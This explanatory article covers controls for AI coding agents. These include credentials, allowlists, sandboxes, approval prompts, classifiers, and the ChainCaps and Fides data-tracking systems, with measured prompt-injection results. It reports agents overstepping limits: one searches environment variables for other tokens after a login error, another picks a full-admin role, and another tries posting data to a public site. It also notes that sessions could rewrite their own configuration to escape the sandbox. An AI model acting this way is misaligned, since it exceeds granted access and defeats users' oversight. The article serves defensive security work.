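Someone who finds a risky combination of servers can disconnect one, but the agent may need them all. Other controls are less restrictive. A narrow credential limits what the agent can reach, a read-only mode prevents writing, and a network allowlist blocks connections to unlisted destinations. Separate sessions keep private data away from untrusted text, a sandbox confines the server's process, and an approval prompt lets a person review an action before it happens.

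### Narrow credentials

A narrow credential is the most dependable of these controls because the service that holds the data enforces it. The drawback is that someone has to work out which tables or repositories the task needs, both at the start and whenever the task changes. For databases, MAP's ceiling on each process can limit a server whose account has too much access.

Narrowing one credential achieves little if the agent can find a broader one. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) describes an agent that met a login error and began searching environment variables and configuration files for other access tokens. The agent was only trying to finish its task, not following a planted instruction. Keeping the main credential out of the agent's reach prevents this. In Claude Code's cloud sessions, according to Anthropic, a proxy outside the sandbox holds the user's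 GitHub token and issues scoped credentials for use inside it.

Agents can also create broad credentials themselves. In an example from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), an employee asked for read-only access to billing and the agent chose a role with full administrative control, but an automated check stopped it.

### Read-only modes

A read-only mode prevents changes and, as in the Supabase case, closes outbound channels that depend on writing. It leaves other outbound channels open, and a person then has to make every change the agent proposes.

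Only about 17% of users had enabled GitHub's read-only mode, the best-known example, according to a March 2026 post by Model Context Protocol. Some of the others need write access, and some may already use a token that can't write, so the figure doesn't measure carelessness. It does suggest that a protection users must turn on themselves won't change most sessions.

GitHub's server has another optional mode, called lockdown mode, which GitHub described in December 2025. In public repositories, it withholds text written by anyone without permission to push code. Requests to read an issue or pull request by such an author return an error. This would have hidden the planted issue in the GitHub demonstration, but it also hides genuine bug reports written by outsiders, which are often the reason people connect an agent to a public repository.

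### Network allowlists

An allowlist lets a process contact only the domains on the list. According to Anthropic, commands in Claude Code's sandbox can reach the internet only through a proxy outside the sandbox, which checks each domain and asks the user about new ones. Anthropic also says the proxy doesn't inspect the contents of the traffic by default.

That matters most when an approved site lets anyone publish. In another of Anthropic's internal examples, an upload to a company drive failed and the agent tried to post the same report on a public code-sharing site. Many developers would allowlist such a site. The automated check that blocked the post now also considers whether the destination of a code upload is public, private or trusted, which a list of domains can't capture.

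Many products also leave the network open or tool servers outside the restriction. GitHub warns that the firewall for its Copilot agent covers only processes the agent starts through its command-line tool, not MCP servers. The Copilot app's local sandbox allows both internet and local network access by default. Docker's *MCP* page says that connecting a tool server doesn't restrict the sandbox's other traffic, and that the first release has no policies specific to MCP. GitHub's *Sandbox Configuration* describes a stricter default for its automated agent workflows, which run behind a firewall that filters by domain.

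The drawback of an allowlist is that someone has to maintain it. Installing a package, calling a new service or previewing a site can fail until someone adds the address, and a user tired of failures may allow far more than the task needs.

### Separate sessions

Splitting a task between two sessions lets one read what strangers wrote and the other open the private data. Meta's Rule of Two recommends this where a task would otherwise combine all three of the rule's properties. The split takes extra time because someone has to carry results between the sessions, and some tasks don't divide well. For example, an engineer who investigates a customer's error needs to compare the customer's message with the company's code.

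Anything passed between the sessions can carry planted text. Claude Code's automated check addresses a version of this problem when one agent delegates work to another. It reviews the assignment when the first agent sends it. It also reviews the second agent's actions before the results come back, because something the second agent read may have misdirected it. If this second review finds a problem, the first agent still receives the results, with a warning attached.

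Developers often give each agent its own Git worktree, a separate working copy of a project. Microsoft's *Understand trust and safety for AI agents* points out that this keeps the agents' code changes separate but doesn't limit their commands or network access.

A host could mark a session as tainted once the agent has read untrusted content and tighten approvals from then on, as the Model Context Protocol post on annotations describes. The user could then connect all the servers at once, but the host would need accurate labels to know which tools bring in untrusted text.

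### What a sandbox covers

A sandbox uses the operating system, a container or a virtual machine to limit which files and network addresses a process can access. Turning one on may not confine everything a coding agent does, though users can easily assume it does. The table shows what four current options cover, according to Anthropic's and Microsoft's documentation.

| Option | What it confines | Local tool servers | Outbound network |
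|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code's sandboxed command tool | Shell commands | Not covered | Approved domains only |
| Claude Code inside Anthropic's sandbox runtime | The whole Claude Code process | Covered | Blocked until the user allows domains |
| Visual Studio Code's agent sandboxing | Shell commands and the processes they start | Covered if configured | Open until the user restricts it |
| Visual Studio Code's sandbox for a single server | One local server, on macOS or Linux | Covered | Set by domain rules for that server |

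Claude Code's built-in option confines the agent's own commands, but a third-party server still runs directly on the user's machine. The sandbox runtime confines that server too, though Anthropic still calls it a beta research preview. None of the four options can confine a remote server's code.

When a user chooses the last option in the table and sandboxes a server, Visual Studio Code automatically approves the server's tool confirmations. Microsoft's *MCP configuration reference* explains that it does so because the server runs in a controlled environment. That is reasonable for a tool that edits local files in one folder. But if the server holds a token for a production database and the allowlist includes that database, the agent can delete records there without a prompt. Only the token's limits can prevent this, because the sandbox protects the user's computer and not the database.

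A sandboxed agent may also be able to change the settings for its next run. Claude Code needs write access to its own configuration folder, and Anthropic warns that a session could use this access to add tool servers or permission rules that take effect outside the sandbox at the next launch. The runtime blocks writes to some of these configuration files by default, and the user has to block writes to the rest.

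### AgentBound's permission manifests

With the sandboxes above, the user has to decide what each server needs. *AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2025) proposes that developers ship each server with a manifest, a short file that declares its capabilities, much as an Android app declares its permissions. The capabilities a manifest can declare include reading files, writing files, reading environment variables and making outgoing connections.

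When a server first runs, the user turns the general capabilities declared in its manifest into specific permissions, such as access to one folder or one web address. AgentBound then starts the server, with no changes to its code, in a container that has no other access. If the agent asks for a kind of access that the manifest doesn't declare, AgentBound stops the run.

Few servers have such a manifest, so the researchers had language models write them from source code and documentation for 296 popular servers. They submitted 96 of the manifests to the developers for review. About 74% of the developers never answered, 17 accepted the manifest, 4 rejected it, and 4 were still discussing it. The paper's headline accuracy of 80.9% is 17 acceptances out of 21 decisions, and with so few decisions the true rate could plausibly be from 60% to 92%.

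Two of the researchers also wrote manifests by hand for 48 servers. The generated manifests agreed with these on 787 of 816 capabilities, or 96.4%. But most servers need only a few of the 17 capabilities, so much of that agreement concerns things a server obviously doesn't do, such as using a camera. A user needs the whole manifest to be right, and only 28 of the 48 (58%) matched exactly. Of the 29 differences, 23 were capabilities the generated manifest had left out. These omissions would make a server fail, which is safer than giving it too much access, although the failure may tempt the user to approve broader access.

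In tests with deliberately malicious or vulnerable servers, AgentBound stopped attacks that needed a forbidden file, command or address. For example, one server tried to steal a login key. With only the network blocked, it could read the key but not send it. With the file blocked as well, it couldn't read the key. AgentBound couldn't stop attacks that stayed within the declared permissions, including one in which a server's tool description redirected payments made through another server.

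The slowdown is small. Starting a server took up to about 0.4 seconds longer, and common operations took less than a millisecond longer on average.

The generated manifests also show why limits on each server aren't enough. Of the 296 servers, 83.1% needed outgoing connections and 74.1% needed to read files, so at least 57% needed both. A correct manifest would give those servers both permissions, which together allow data theft, so protection would depend on which folders and addresses the user chose.

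### Approval prompts and the people who answer them

An approval prompt is useful only if people read it. In March, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users accepted 93% of prompts, and by August the rate had risen to 97%. Most prompts concern harmless commands, so a high acceptance rate doesn't prove that people have stopped paying attention.

An experiment gives stronger evidence. Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers, who thought they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through, one approval prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command, although approving it did nothing. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

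Anthropic's automated classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%). The testers caught only 6 that it missed, so using both would have blocked 943. The testers had no code of their own at risk, and people may well be more careful with their own projects. Anthropic also published the results to explain why it was making the classifier the default. But neither fact easily explains the fall from 17% to 5% over a session, because the conditions were the same throughout.

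By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had also written a rule that lets some shell commands run without the host asking for approval. Many of these rules allow anything that runs through Python or another interpreter, which is nearly the same as allowing every command.

Since August, new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans have used the classifier instead of permission prompts. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the tools' results, so text planted in a web page can't reach it directly. A separate check scans those results for planted instructions.

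In the March report, the classifier let through 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone further than the user wanted, and it blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could be from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic says the classifier usually erred by treating something the user had said as consent for more than it covered. The company doesn't consider the classifier a replacement for careful review of important systems.

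Trajectory Labs tested the classifier for Anthropic by making 720 prompt injection attempts on each of three current Claude models, and none succeeded. Most of this resistance came from the models themselves, since the average success rate was only 0.09% without the classifier or any other added safeguard.

People may make better decisions if they have fewer to make. Claude Code users reject 39% of Claude's plans, compared with 3% of individual prompts, although some of those rejections probably reflect a preference for another approach. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, suggest asking the user whether to trust a source instead of asking about each action. If an email contains a to-do list with ten items, the user can confirm once that the email is trustworthy instead of giving ten separate approvals. That one decision then matters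 more, because any instruction planted in the email would also be trusted.

### ChainCaps: limits that stay with the data

Even an attentive reviewer may not know where the data in a call came from. *From Tool Connection to Execution Control* (2026) tested authorization checks on individual calls and found that they can't detect sensitive content sent as an ordinary input to an approved destination. For example, the email tool, recipient and sender may all be permitted even though the text summarizes something confidential.

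*ChainCaps* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by attaching limits to the data. Its proxy sits between the agent and the tool servers, neither of which has to change. The proxy gives every value, such as a file's contents or a tool's result, a budget, which is the set of destinations the value may still reach. Each destination, or sink, consists of an operation and a scope, such as sending to addresses that start with a certain prefix or writing in a certain folder. Permission for a wide scope includes the narrower scopes within it.

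Whoever deploys the agent writes manifests that set the starting limits. Init(o) is the budget of anything that comes from source o, and Pass(t) is the most that any result of tool t may reach. When a tool combines values x₁ to xₖ into a result y, the transfer rule sets the new budget:

B(y) = Pass(t) ∩ B(x₁) ∩ … ∩ B(xₖ)

The sink rule applies before a tool does anything that has an outside effect. If Req(t, a) is the destination that a call to tool t with inputs a requires, and D(a) is the set of values that contributed to those inputs, the proxy allows the call only if:

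Req(t, a) ∈ B(x) for every x in D(a)

The paper's example is an agent that prepares a summary for executives. It reads a salary spreadsheet, fetches industry figures from the web, summarizes both, and emails the result to a distribution list. Each call is permitted, but together they send salary data to people who shouldn't have it. In a simplified version with two destinations, the budgets would be:

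B(salaries) = {display}

B(industry figures) = {display, email}

Pass(summarize) = {display, email}

B(summary) = {display, email} ∩ {display} ∩ {display, email} = {display}

The agent can show the summary to the user, but the proxy blocks the email because "email" isn't in the summary's budget. Rewording the summary or passing it through more tools doesn't unblock the email, since each step can only keep or shrink the budget. If the email is legitimate, an authorized person can release the data with a signed token that works once, for that request only.

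The proxy can't determine which parts of the context led the model to write a particular input. It therefore keeps one budget for the whole context, the intersection of the budgets of everything the model has read, and applies it to whatever the model writes next. After the agent opens the salary file, the proxy would block even an email that has nothing to do with salaries, such as one about lunch.

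### Why a chain of calls can't regain authority

The paper's central result is a non-amplification theorem. Let O(a) be all the original sources that contributed to a call's inputs, directly or through other tools. If ChainCaps allows the call without a release token, then:

Req(t, a) ∈ Init(o) for every o in O(a)

Data from several sources can reach a destination only if data from each source could have reached it alone. This holds because data that comes straight from a source has that source's initial budget, and every later step intersects the budgets of its inputs, which can't add a destination that one of them lacked. The final budget therefore contains only destinations that are in every source's initial budget, and the sink rule permits only destinations in the final budget.

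The theorem holds for a chain of any length, whether or not planted text has misled the model. It also avoids the problem that McCullough and Spera described, in which parts that are safe alone become unsafe together, because ChainCaps checks each use of the data rather than trying to show that a set of tools is safe. Intersections still work when someone adds another server.

In the earlier example with three servers, the engineer could keep the web server connected. The agent could search the web freely until it opened the database. After that, the proxy would block searches unless the tables' budgets allowed them. Disconnecting the web server would remove all web access.

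### How well ChainCaps worked

Jiang and colleagues tested ChainCaps with 56 attack tasks and 26 ordinary ones, running each three times on five models.

| Model | Attack success without ChainCaps | Attack success with ChainCaps | Ordinary tasks completed with ChainCaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 67.8% | 4.8% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.2% | 3.6% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 31.5% | 3.6% | 96% |
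| GPT-5.1 | 53.6% | 2.4% | 100% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 53.0% | 0.0% | 96% |

The success rates without ChainCaps are much higher than those for current models in prompt injection tests. The ChainCaps tests used older models, and the researchers chose tasks that concentrate on unsafe combinations, including some in which no outsider misleads the agent. The proxy added a median of 0.13 milliseconds to each call.

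Three kinds of attack caused most of the remaining failures. About 8% of indirect injections succeeded on the four models other than Qwen, as did 8% of attacks that moved data through a command line and 5% of those that disguised what a program would do. A command line is a problem because one call can start a script that reads and sends data where the proxy can't see it. *Flowsh* (2026) applies similar tracking inside the command line.

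The controls probably block more legitimate work than the completion rates of 96–100% suggest. ChainCaps wrongly blocked 45% of a harder set of ordinary tasks. Resetting the context budget between tasks reduced this to 20%, which suggests that separate sessions and data tracking work best together. A reset is safe only if the model's context is cleared too, since otherwise the agent would still have the salary data but not the limits on using it.

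The quality of the manifests mattered most of all:

| Who wrote the manifests | Attacks blocked | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 100% | 100% |
| People following a checklist | 90.9% | 100% |
| People without guidance ("naive") | 27.3% | 50% |

The naive manifests let most attacks through and blocked half of the legitimate work. The test was probably small, because the percentages correspond to 10 and 3 out of 11. Even so, the difference between 100% and 27.3% is too large to ignore, and the main results in the five-model table used expert manifests. The gain from a checklist is encouraging because a company could provide one cheaply.

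### Honest servers and visible flows

The theorem assumes that every relevant call passes through the proxy, that the manifests correctly describe what each tool reads and where it sends data, and that the data moves in ways the proxy can detect. Jiang and colleagues exclude compromised servers and hidden channels from the guarantee.

Real servers often break the second assumption. Shi and colleagues found a PDF converter described as working locally. If its manifest were based on that description, the proxy would let a confidential file through. A sandbox with a network allowlist could still stop the converter from uploading the file. Neither control would stop the hidden copies that postmark-mcp sent through an approved mail service.

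### Fides and its cost in completed tasks

Microsoft's Fides, which came first, also tracks data. It gives each value two labels, as described in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025). The confidentiality label lists who may read the value, and the integrity label records whether an outsider could have influenced it. Fides can require that every recipient of a message may read its contents, and that no untrusted text influenced the decision to take an important action. The integrity rule lets Fides stop harmful changes as well as leaks.

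To prevent one untrusted email from restricting the whole session, Fides stores the email as a variable that the main model can pass to tools without reading it. To get information from the email, the main model can query a second model that has no tools and must answer in a fixed form, such as yes or no. A yes-or-no answer can still be wrong, but it cannot contain a planted instruction.

Jiang and colleagues report that ChainCaps blocked more recorded attacks than Fides, for example 58.9% against 16.7% on Claude Sonnet 4's runs. They tested a simplified model of Fides with a single secrecy level for each value, not the program itself. Fides's reader lists also combine by intersection. If A, B and C may read one document and B, C and D another, only B and C may read a text based on both. The comparison therefore shows the weakness of simple labels more than any weakness of Fides. ChainCaps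 can still express limits that reader lists can't easily capture, such as allowing a value into one folder but not another.

With suitable policies, Fides stopped every injection attack in AgentDojo, a standard test of agents that handle email, banking, travel and messaging. Like ChainCaps, it assumes that the tools themselves are honest. An observer can still learn something about private data from which tools the agent calls, since those choices can depend on the data even when the data itself isn't passed on.

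Such strict defences can prevent the agent from finishing some tasks alone. Kolluri and colleagues, also at Microsoft, put the loss at up to 30% of AgentDojo's tasks, but argue that the comparison with an undefended agent is unfair because that agent would in practice need a person to approve its important actions. When they counted those approvals, OpenAI's o3-mini could finish only 24.3% of tasks without help if every important action needed approval. It finished 50.1% with Fides and 59.1% with Prudentia, an extension that tells the model about the rules so that it can plan around them. Data tracking can thus reduce the number of approval prompts if the user is willing to let the agent act whenever the rules are satisfied, though the rules don't catch a model's ordinary mistakes.

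### Which control suits which combination

The table below matches the controls to the combinations of access described earlier, for an agent that also reads untrusted content. These matches are inferences from the evidence above.

| Access | First control to apply | If the task needs more access | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read | A credential for only the data the task needs | Keep every outbound channel closed, including images and link previews | Slanted answers |
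| Network | An allowlist of domains | Review of recipients and of where uploads become public | Leaks of the conversation through approved sites |
| Write | A read-only mode | An account that can change only certain records, with approval for deletions | Bad changes to those records |
| Read + network | Separate sessions, or no outbound tool | ChainCaps or Fides, with carefully written policies | Leaks by dishonest or misdescribed servers |
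| Read + write | A read-only mode | A narrow write account, and a check on anything later sessions will read | Planted text in shared files or memory |
| Network + write | A sandbox around the agent and its local servers, with an allowlist | Protected configuration files and approval for new software | Harmful downloads from approved sites |
| All three | Separate sessions with different credentials | A sandbox, data tracking and approval for the few actions nobody can undo | Mistakes in the policies and failures of attention |

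Controls that remove access come first because they don't require anyone to notice an attack. Approval is required only for deleting data, installing software and other actions that are hard to undo, since people seem to read prompts more carefully when they see fewer of them.
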